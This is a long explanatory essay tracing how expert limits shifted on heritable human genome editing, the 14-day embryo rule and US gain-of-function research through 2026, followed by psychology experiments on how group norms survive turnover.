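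The line between treatment and enhancement is less clear to begin with. An edit that lowered a child's cholesterol for life might prevent a heart attack, which seems like treatment, but the child would not be ill, and almost any child could benefit.

In an earlier book, *Playing God?* (2002), Evans argued that government commissions had also changed what people argued about. Theologians and some scientists had once debated what human beings ought to become. Commissions preferred questions about safety and consent, which professional bioethicists could answer without settling that larger question. If Evans is right, the broader objections to germline editing faded partly because the people making them lost their audience, not because anyone refuted them.

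### From consensus to conditions

CRISPR made the question urgent. Early in 2015 a group that included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, both signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, asked for guidance on human genome editing and discouraged clinical use in the meantime. That December, Baltimore chaired the organising committee of an international summit in Washington. The organisers said scientists should be free to edit embryos for basic research as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. They called clinical use irresponsible unless the safety questions had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not say how to measure consensus, but on such a divisive subject the condition nearly gave the public a veto.

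In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies dropped the requirement for consensus. It concluded that clinical trials could be permissible for parents who had no reasonable alternative. Doctors could edit only to prevent a serious disease, and only by changing a gene known to cause it into a version already common among healthy people. The committee also required good preclinical evidence, strict oversight and follow-up over several generations, and it opposed enhancement for the time being. Its formal conditions called for continuing public participation instead of consensus. Martin and Turkmendag read the committee as requiring broad public support, but even that is a lower standard than consensus. The committee also asked for justification of any limit on reproductive liberty, they note, whereas in 2015 the people who wanted to edit had to make the case.

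The Nuffield Council went further in July 2018. Its two main tests were that the editing be consistent with the welfare of the future person and that it respect social justice and solidarity. The Council dropped the requirements that the disease be serious and that the parents have no alternative. It even discussed, as distant possibilities, edits that might help people tolerate the conditions of space flight or give them "supersenses or superabilities". It still wanted a broad public debate before any change in the law, research into the consequences, and a licence from the British fertility regulator for each case.

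### He Jiankui

Four months later the world learned that a scientist had already done it. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. When his team fertilised the women's eggs, they injected CRISPR to try to make the children resistant to HIV. It was meant to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. The children did not need editing to avoid infection from their fathers, because washing the sperm prevents that, and the team had also washed the sperm.

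One of the women gave birth to twin girls in autumn 2018. The news broke on 25 November, and three days later He Jiankui defended the experiment at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. His data suggested that the editing had disrupted both copies of the gene in one twin but only one copy in the other, who would have little protection from HIV. Both girls had new mutations that nobody had studied in a person, rather than the natural variant that protects some Europeans.

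Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethical approval. He also had other people take blood tests in place of the men with HIV, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. The court also revealed that a third edited child had been born.

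The experiment met almost none of the criteria that the American committee had set in 2017. There were safer ways to prevent infection, the mutations were not ones common among healthy people, and the team had worked in secret. Experts could therefore condemn it without giving up their view that a properly run trial might be acceptable. The Hong Kong organisers condemned it in the same statement in which they proposed a pathway towards trials.

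In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing. They proposed that no country allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years consulting other countries, and established that the use was justified and had broad consensus among its own people. This restored the requirement for broad consensus that the American committee had dropped, although consensus in one country would now be enough. Berg, then 92, signed the call, but Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, did not.

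### After the scandal

The US academies and the Royal Society responded to the births by setting up an international commission, which reported in September 2020. It said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could edit embryos precisely and reliably, which they could not yet do. It also said the first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, and only for parents who could not otherwise have a healthy, genetically related child. For example, if both parents had cystic fibrosis, every child would inherit it. Some other parents would qualify if very few of their embryos were likely to be healthy and they had already tried embryo screening without success.

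These rules were much stricter than the Nuffield Council's. But the commission's job was to work out how a country could proceed, and it left each country to decide, after a public dialogue, whether to do so. It did not require the consensus that the 2015 organisers had wanted.

The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, returned to a more cautious position. They said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", because it was not yet safe enough and no adequate system existed to govern it. They also left open whether anyone should ever use it. They gave no detailed list of permitted diseases and did not repeat the call for a pathway to trials.

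| Experts | Would they allow a pregnancy? | For what purpose? | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, 2015 | Not yet | To be judged case by case | Broad consensus first |
| US academies, 2017 | Yes, in trials, given enough evidence | Serious disease, with no reasonable alternative | Continuing participation |
| Nuffield Council, 2018 | Yes, in principle | Any use consistent with the person's welfare and social justice | Broad debate before the law changes |
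| US academies and Royal Society, 2020 | Not until editing is reliable | Serious single-gene disease, with few or no healthy embryos | Dialogue before each country decides |
| London summit, 2023 | Not at this time | Left open | Debate on whether to use it at all |

He Jiankui's experiment can't have caused the main loosening, because experts had dropped the requirement for broad societal consensus in 2017 and the limit to serious disease in mid-2018, before the experiment became public. Their later positions were stricter. His punishment presumably also discouraged imitators. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for pregnancy, but nobody is known to have produced another edited child since the three in China.

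The affair probably strengthened the norm against editing a baby without permission, but it seems to have weakened the taboo on proposing to do so with permission. Critics concentrated on the forged approval, the secrecy, the weak medical case and the poor editing, all of which a more careful scientist could avoid. Experts who wanted to prevent a repetition then had to describe what an acceptable trial would look like, which made discussing one more respectable. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that some people even took the births as evidence of safety, since nobody had reported any problems with the twins.

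In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and a trade body, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on germline editing. Their main reason was that it was unsafe and likely to remain so for years. They may also have wanted to protect their members' somatic therapies, which could suffer if the public confused them with germline editing. The NIH subcommittee had benefited from the same distinction between somatic and germline work forty years earlier.

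### The 14-day limit

Experts have also reconsidered a limit on growing embryos, even though that limit is very clear. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers grow human embryos for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the first sign of the body's axis appears, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins. Scientists at first disliked the committee's restrictions. But according to Martin and Turkmendag, the limit helped persuade Parliament to allow embryo research at all. Other countries copied it.

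For three decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely affected researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Scientists soon began arguing for more time. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, and in 2024 the British fertility regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. Only Parliament can make that change, because the limit is in a statute.

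In 2016, researchers could see for the first time what the 14-day rule prevented them from learning, but no discovery that year changed the moral status of a two-week-old embryo. Evans's account of weak barriers doesn't explain this case well, because everyone can tell day 14 from day 15. The case suggests that a clear limit can last a long time merely because nobody is able to cross it. The germline moratorium may have seemed stronger than it was for the same reason, since experts began removing its conditions within five years of CRISPR's arrival.

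### The 2026 embryo studies

By 2020 researchers had learned that ordinary CRISPR was much more dangerous in embryos than many had hoped. It cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly. Up to half of an edited embryo's cells could end up with missing or extra pieces of chromosome, or lose whole chromosomes. Base editing, which David Liu of Harvard and colleagues introduced in 2016, nicks one strand and changes a single DNA letter. In 2025 doctors used base editing to cure a baby of a potentially lethal disorder, as Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times.

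On 1 June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University released results from base editing in human embryos. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) targeted *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. They injected the editor at the one-cell stage and later examined individual cells. Of 77 cells from one group of 13 embryos, 61% had the *PCSK9* edit in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had no edit.

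The team used ordinary CRISPR on the same genes for comparison. When they tried to copy the DNA around the target in those embryos, 35% of attempts produced nothing, probably because the DNA was missing or badly damaged. All the base-edited samples produced copies of normal length. Some of the other results were much worse:

- Seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell were mosaic, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edit. Clinics test an embryo by taking cells from the part that becomes the placenta, so they could miss a different result in the fetus.
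- None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA developed past the first few cell divisions. When the team injected it as a ready-made protein into fertilised eggs, 8 of 25 reached the later stages.
- The guide molecule for the haemoglobin genes also led the editor to the wrong places. It changed 11 of 14 suspect sites, one of them in about 37% of DNA readings. The *PCSK9* guide was far more accurate, with one known error at a rate below 1%.

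*Nature* published the study on 9 September, with less reassuring findings. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that large deletions occurred after base editing, though much less often than with CRISPR. The study's new title, given in full in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), no longer includes the words "without chromosomal alterations". In some experiments editing succeeded in every cell, but Egli said doctors could not currently use the method safely.

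On 25 June, a Cambridge team published its own base-editing study in *Nature*, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026). The team disabled the gene *NANOG* to find out what it does. Twelve of 28 embryos, about the usual proportion in fertility clinics, began to form blastocysts, the stage reached after five or six days. The intended edit appeared in 84.8% of 46 samples from those 12 embryos. The team found no lost chromosome material in 23 samples from five embryos, and the error rate was at most 0.15% at the ten sites where unintended edits were most likely. These results are encouraging, but Columbia's first analysis, which covered more samples, also found no large deletions.

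Without *NANOG*, the embryos could not form the cells that develop into the body, so this edit could never produce a baby. The researchers worked under a licence and kept the embryos for at most six and a half days, according to the University of Cambridge. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, stressed in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to base editing revealing role of master gene (NANOG)* that the paper was about basic biology, not gene-edited babies.

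The line between research and treatment is not entirely firm. One of the Cambridge researchers wrote in Progress Educational Trust's *Base editing in human embryos* that CRISPR would almost certainly have answered the team's question. After attending a citizens' jury, the researcher had become interested in techniques that might one day be useful for treatment, and also expected base editing to give cleaner results. Scientists who exempt basic research from a ban also let people improve the tools that the banned use would need.

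The Columbia study caused more alarm. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that the team may have broken it. Saha objected that the embryos had no disease to correct. Egli replied that the work showed how toxic the method could be. The study's first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the aim was to understand DNA repair, not to develop a way of modifying embryos. The "floodgates" Komor spoke of were already partly open, because researchers in China had been base editing embryos since 2017.

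### The case for the change

Defenders of the change can make a good case that experts had sound reasons for it. The 1982 commissioners had mostly said "not yet", and a British committee said in 1992 that too little was known about the risks to future generations. People who object on those grounds ought to reconsider when the tools improve. Experts also became more cautious when the evidence was unfavorable. The 2020 commission reported after studies of chromosome damage had begun to appear, and it was stricter than the Nuffield Council had been. None of these groups has told doctors to go ahead with germline editing.

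Consensus may also never have been a fair condition. A determined minority could block a treatment forever, even if it was safe and the parents had no other way to have a healthy child of their own. Embryo screening does not help everyone. Jerabek and colleagues point out that few screened cycles end in a birth, and editing might increase the number of embryos available to implant.

Critics reply that there are few such parents. In June 2026, *China Science Daily* reported that Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had called embryo editing for disease redundant because screening already prevents families from passing on genetic disorders. The range of purposes under discussion is also widening again. Jerabek and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their edits would qualify under the 2020 rules, but they mention recent work suggesting that heritable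 editing could prevent common conditions such as heart disease.

The defence is strongest for the safety conditions, which experts have kept and sometimes tightened. It does not explain why they dropped the requirement for public consensus in 2017 and the limit to serious disease in 2018. The American committee acknowledged at the time that considerable technical problems remained. No safety experiment could show that the public's agreement was unnecessary or that a mild disease was a good enough reason to edit. Those changes were erosion, although the experts may have been right to make them.

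The sociologist Santiago Molina followed genome-editing scientists from 2015 to 2019 and interviewed more than 60 researchers and regulators. In *How Scientists Produce Institutions* (2021), he argues that scientists kept control of the rules by resisting regulators and co-opting bioethicists, while patients and disability campaigners had little say. A public veto would have threatened that control, so scientists had a reason to prefer public consultation.

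Bower and colleagues, the Cambridge team, still say that clinical use must not go ahead without "broad societal debate and support". If researchers solve the problems of mosaicism and stray edits, most of the current official case against a first trial will disappear, and the argument will be about how much public support is enough.

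## How gain-of-function rules followed successive alarms

American restrictions on gain-of-function research tightened in 2012, loosened in 2013, tightened in 2014, loosened in 2017 and then tightened three times between 2024 and 2026. An alarm preceded each tightening. Only the first was certainly about a gain-of-function experiment. The most influential was about the origin of COVID-19, which is still unresolved.

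### The ferret papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Rotterdam team had an H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had a similar result. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The NIH had partly funded both studies.

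The US government referred the two papers to its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. It had never given such advice before. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced their 60-day pause.

The researchers won the argument about publication within that period. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full, partly because nobody had a quick way to pass the withheld details to the health officials who needed them. In March the advisory board considered revised papers, which made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died from the virus. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

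That same week the government issued its first policy on "dual-use" research, useful work that someone could also use to do harm. It required federal agencies to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins and look for seven kinds of worrying results. A companion policy in September 2014 gave universities part of the job, on the grounds that they are "most familiar with" the research in their own buildings (Federal Register, 2014).

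The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said it had served its purpose. Colleagues with American funding had to wait a few more weeks, until the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set conditions for paying for such work. Among other things, the department had to be satisfied that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer experiment would answer the question.

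Only the researchers' word kept this pause going, so if weak anchoring were the whole explanation, it should have lapsed in March 2012. Instead, the researchers extended it by ten months because governments had not finished their reviews. They then resumed work without having shown that the viruses were less dangerous than people feared, so the loosening was erosion, even though they had planned from the start to resume. The people who set up the restraint remained in charge of it throughout.

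### The accidents of 2014

The anthrax incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was the first of three alarms that summer. In July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and no gain-of-function experiment was involved. But critics of the flu research had been arguing that even the best laboratories make mistakes, and they could now cite three recent examples from government laboratories.

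Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, co-founded the Cambridge Working Group, which called that July for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens, pending a risk assessment. Hundreds of scientists signed its statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do the work safely under existing rules.

The two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used American records of infections in high-containment laboratories, which suggested about a 0.2% chance of an accidental infection per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and about 0.1% that a laboratory doing this work for a year would start a pandemic. Fouchier objected that the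 records came from ordinary laboratories, and that his own had many more safeguards. By his calculation, his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

The incidents of 2014 were evidence about the first number in that multiplication, the chance of an accident, so they gave officials a legitimate reason to tighten the rules. They did not show whether an altered virus would spread among people or how many it would kill.

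On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The NIH halted about twenty projects and later exempted about half.

### Review in place of a ban

The government commissioned a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. The consultants compared the risks of different experiments but did not estimate the probability of a pandemic, because data on human error were too sparse. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that most gain-of-function research raised no unusual concern and that a small subset needed extra review.

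The Obama administration published guidance for such a review in January 2017. HHS adopted its own version that December, and the NIH lifted the funding pause. After that, an HHS panel was to examine any proposed research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and the NIH could fund the work if the panel found that the benefits justified the risks.

This was revision for the many projects that the advisers considered harmless, but closer to erosion for the small subset. The assessment had not shown those experiments to be safer than people had thought. Officials had decided that they could manage the danger case by case.

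The panel considered only three projects in its first few years, mainly because the NIH decided which proposals to send it. The panel approved flu experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of the approvals from a magazine report in 2019. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested the secrecy. Until then the argument over these rules had mostly been among scientists and officials.

### A pandemic of disputed origin

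COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, a city with a leading laboratory for the study of bat coronaviruses. The NIH had indirectly funded some of that laboratory's research through an American group, EcoHealth Alliance. In 2016 NIH staff decided that the group's planned experiments fell outside the funding pause. In 2021 the agency told Congress that one of these experiments had made infected mice unexpectedly sicker and that EcoHealth should have reported this promptly. It added that the viruses studied were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it.

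Scientists and governments still disagree about where the pandemic virus came from. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June an advisory group to the World Health Organization said most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group had requested.

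A suspected harm can justify a rule without proof that it happened. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that research caused a pandemic that killed millions has good reason to want more caution. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued along these lines at the signing of the 2025 executive order. He warned that an altered microbe "might leak out by accident even and cause a pandemic" (Reason, 2025), a concern that does not depend on what happened in Wuhan.

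It is harder to derive a particular rule from the suspicion. A laboratory leak could have involved an engineered virus, which would support limits on gain-of-function research. It could equally have involved a natural virus that researchers had collected from bats, which a ban on engineering would not have prevented. If the virus came from an animal market, research on animal viruses may be more valuable than it seemed. Politicians who are sure of one explanation can choose a rule to match. In April 2025, the White House announced on its website that the virus came from a laboratory.

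Well before that, in December 2022, Congress ordered the White House science office to review the rules on risky pathogen research and barred HHS from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern. The advisory board recommended broader oversight the following month. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that merged the dual-use rules with the 2017 review system and covered far more pathogens. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, universities waited anxiously for the NIH to explain how it would apply the policy, because the agency funds most of the research concerned.

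The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. According to a compliance notice from the University of Maine, the NIH would terminate projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research if foreign organisations were doing them in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend all other projects that met the definition, including unfunded collaborations, at least until the new policy arrived.

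The new policy came more than ten months after the order's deadline. In September 2025, when the deadline had already passed, Reason reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research, frustrating critics who had expected it to stop.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The government released its replacement on 28 July 2026. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function under two conditions. It must be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. It must also seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

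- making a biological agent more harmful
- undermining immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist drugs or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The 2012 dual-use policy listed the same seven outcomes in nearly the same words. Under that policy, they led to a review if the work involved one of 15 listed agents. Fourteen years later, they rule out federal funding, whatever the agent.

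Federal agencies also cannot fund any life sciences research in countries of concern, or with listed foreign institutions and individuals elsewhere. They can fund research in other countries after checking that oversight there meets American standards.

Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can receive funding after a review. The researcher and a committee of at least five people at their institution must first assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous. A single national board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 days if the work is urgent because of an emergency or national security. According to Huxiu, Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work.

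The board has limited independence, because the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and the agency still makes the final funding decision. But it is more open than the 2017 panel. The government must name its members, and the board must report publicly every year. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern.

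An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal grants and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years, and agencies may hold it responsible for an employee's violation. Every recipient must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, so a university that knowingly misdescribed a project could face a fraud suit and triple damages. Researchers whose work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

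None of this forbids privately funded research. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must look for dangerous projects in its non-federally funded research and report them every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. Oversight is optional for an institution that takes no federal money, although ignoring it may affect later applications. Officials concede in a footnote to the policy, which ASPR published, that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a listed foreign entity. An interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

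### Missed deadlines and suspended projects

Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance. Those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November if counted from the policy's date of 20 July, or on 26 October and 25 November if counted from its release. The agencies do not appear to have published the guidance or named the board by early December. They could argue that the guidance isn't late, because another passage of the policy gives department heads 180 days, which would run until January 2027.

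NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspension of flagged projects will end only when both the guidance and the review system exist, so a delay in either prolongs it. The 40 projects suspended in 2025 are therefore probably still waiting, along with several that the NIH has paused since. They include the tuberculosis studies and work on antibodies against deadly viruses. Huxiu reports that the antibody researchers do not handle the viruses directly. Some of these projects may prove acceptable under the policy, but nobody can rule on them yet.

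### Objections from both camps

Even Lipsitch, now at Stanford, dislikes the wording. He and Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, fear that its vagueness will discourage research that carries very little risk. Gronvall added that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is why they run it.

The policy's text supports Lipsitch's complaint that it might prove either too lax or too strict. A project with a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome can't be funded, while one with a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome goes to review, and the policy gives no numbers for either term. Officials should also weigh the possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm, according to a footnote. If they do that when deciding whether research is dangerous, the ban becomes a balancing test, and a generous official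 could approve a great deal. A cautious official could use the same wording to reject routine work on drug resistance.

Gronvall also doubts the government's motives. She told *Science* that the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease (reprinted by SEJ). She thinks earlier administrations tried to keep pathogen controls from obstructing work on treatments, while this one treats scientists as the enemy. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology was less critical in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards but said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Others quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function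 Policy* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

Supporters of the policy can point out that under the 2017 rules it replaces, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it, and hardly any projects were reviewed. Gronvall's criticism shows that a broad rule has drawbacks, but not that the old rules were adequate.

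### Who drove each change

| Change | Alarm or pressure | Main drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 voluntary pause | Ferret experiments | Flu researchers and the advisory board's chair |
| 2013 resumption | Researchers' wish to continue | The same flu researchers |
| 2014 funding pause | Laboratory accidents | White House officials, after a campaign by scientists |
| 2017 review system | Stalled projects; completed risk assessment | Officials and scientific advisers |
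| 2024 policy | COVID-19 | Congress, then advisers and officials |
| 2025 executive order | Suspicion of a laboratory leak | The president and his appointees |
| 2026 policy | The same suspicion | The same politicians and appointees |

Scientists drove the early changes, while politicians drove the recent ones. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented the new policy as fulfilling a promise from his confirmation hearing. The day after the policy came out, Anthony Fauci, who used to run the NIH institute that funded the ferret studies, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee to answer questions about COVID-19. He declined to answer dozens of them, invoking the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee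 hearing* (2026).

Politicians do not always tighten the rules, though. In 2025 the NIH closed a research network meant to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, calling it "unsafe". SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that Congress forced the administration to restore it for at least a year as part of a budget deal. The NIH complied but barred the network from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which the network's researchers say defeats much of its purpose.

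Turnover explains little of this history. Fouchier and Kawaoka led the researchers' pause, ended it a year later and won approval for new experiments in 2018. Lipsitch was pressing for tighter rules at both the start and the end of the period. Trump was president both when the government lifted its own pause in 2017 and when it imposed the much stronger ban, and the obvious difference is that a pandemic came in between.

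New evidence explains part of the tightening in 2014, and fading alarm may have made it easier to loosen the rules in 2017. But a purely evidence-based policy should have become stricter or more lenient as people learned more about the risk of particular experiments. The rules changed even though people had learned rather little about that risk, and no agreed measurement ever resolved the difference between Lipsitch's estimate and Fouchier's.

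### Is an outside rule still a norm?

The 2026 ban is not yet a norm among the scientists it governs, and it may never become one. Before the government intervened, they disagreed about the very experiments it now refuses to fund, and in 2014 they organised into two opposing groups.

Rules imposed from outside a field can become norms over time. Molecular biologists grumbled about the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines, yet local safety committees became an ordinary part of laboratory life. Annual training and written declarations could have the same effect on virologists. But the 1976 guidelines had the advantage that prominent biologists had asked for them and helped write them. Many virologists regard the present ban as political punishment for COVID-19, and those who do are likely to do only what it requires.

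The policy could weaken existing restraint. Some virologists privately think that certain experiments are too dangerous, and they can say so to a colleague more easily when the objection is about safety than when it sounds like support for one political party. Lipsitch still wants strict controls while criticising the government's version, which suggests that the political association has not silenced everyone.

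The best test would be how laboratories outside the ban behave. If privately funded researchers also avoid these experiments, they probably share the expectation. Universities' annual reports should contain some evidence of this, but agencies may treat the reports as confidential business information, so outsiders might not see it.

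## What replacing a group's members does to its rules

Psychologists have tested the effect of turnover by planting a norm in a small group and then replacing the members one at a time. The norm faded sooner when newcomers could see for themselves that it was wrong than when they couldn't easily check. In the three scientific cases, though, most of the loosening happened while the founders were still active, so their departure can't be the main explanation.

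### An exaggeration that wore off

A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to drift. In 1961 the psychologists R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion to start a false tradition. They formed groups of two to four people, including confederates secretly working for the experimenters. The confederates said aloud that the light had moved about 15 inches, while people judging alone usually said about four. After each round, a newcomer replaced one member. The replacements continued long after the last confederate had gone.

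Each replacement counts as one generation. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that traces of the exaggeration survived for about four or five generations after the last confederate left. After that, estimates returned to normal. The decline was gradual because newcomers gave a figure between what they heard and what they saw, and the next newcomer heard that lower figure.

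Only one person changed in each generation, so four or five generations is less impressive than it sounds. In a group of four that always loses its longest-serving member, someone who sat with a confederate is still there for three rounds after the last confederate leaves. The tradition in such a group therefore outlasted the people who had sat with a confederate by only a round or two.

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that a belief needs some value of its own to persist, because social influence alone could not withstand "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction" (quoted in Caldwell and Eve, 2014, *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*). If that is true of science, a taboo that rests only on its founders' prestige should gradually give way to whatever researchers would have done without it.

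In most later experiments, arbitrary norms faded faster. In 1976 MacNeil and Sherif used the same illusion and varied the planted estimate. The further it was from what people normally saw, the sooner it disappeared. Weick and Gilfillan (1971) taught groups different strategies for a shared task. According to Caldwell and Eve, groups passed on one effective strategy faithfully for generations but soon gave up a more complicated one. The setting mattered too. In 1977 Lynne Zucker found that the exaggerated estimate lasted longer when she told participants they belonged to an organisation.

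### Traditions that pay

Most research restraints are not arbitrary in this sense, because their founders asked colleagues to give up an immediate benefit to avoid a later harm. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) gave students that kind of choice, with money at stake.

Groups of four students solved anagrams and had to agree each time on a red card or a blue one. A red anagram earned each student 10 cents. A blue one earned 25 cents, but a break of one, two or three minutes followed, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute, so red paid better overall when the breaks were long, although blue looked more attractive. Every 12 minutes a new student replaced the longest-serving one, for 10 to 15 generations.

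With three-minute breaks, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, and they mostly kept choosing it as the membership changed. With one-minute breaks, blue paid slightly better, but the difference was too small for most groups to notice, and their choices fluctuated. A tradition could therefore survive complete turnover if it paid noticeably better than the alternative.

The students also began teaching newcomers their rule almost as soon as the newcomers sat down, and some groups deliberately chose blue once to show a newcomer what happened. In the sessions with longer breaks, about 10% of the rules students gave newcomers were false, and some students exaggerated the length of the break. People who want a newcomer to follow a sensible rule may overstate the danger of breaking it.

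The founders of a research taboo can't let newcomers try the forbidden experiment once to see what happens. Newcomers must take the danger on trust, which can also preserve a bad tradition. In two pilot sessions, groups kept choosing blue even though red would have paid more. When the experimenter made them choose red a few times, they didn't notice that no break followed and went straight back to blue.

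### When newcomers cannot check

Caldwell and Eve tested the effect of uncertainty with towers of spaghetti and modelling clay. Each participant saw photographs of the previous two towers in a chain and then built one, earning more for a taller tower. The experimenters had secretly built the first two towers in each chain, using one of two designs. They told some participants that they would test each tower's strength before measuring it. No tests took place, but the warning made it harder to predict whether a new design would pay.

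Participants who expected the tests copied more. Even the third, fourth and fifth builders in those chains, who had never seen the experimenters' towers, copied features of the original design. In the other chains, the later towers were no closer to their own chain's original than to the alternative design. One design produced noticeably shorter towers, but participants copied it about as faithfully as the better one.

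A useless habit can also survive. In *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018), a computer awarded points at intervals while a rectangle on the screen was a certain colour, whatever the participant did. A confederate clicked on the rectangle during those periods, as if clicking earned the points, and stopped when the colour changed. Six people then took turns, each after watching the one before. In one chain, the first five copied the confederate's pattern and the last abandoned it. In another, where participants also instructed their successors, all six kept to it. When the experimenters switched the colours at every replacement, the pattern broke down.

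Each condition had only two chains, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against Jacobs and Campbell's view that a lasting tradition must have some value. The results probably differed because people watching the light could see that the exaggerated estimates were wrong, while people who clicked kept receiving points and saw no sign that clicking was unnecessary.

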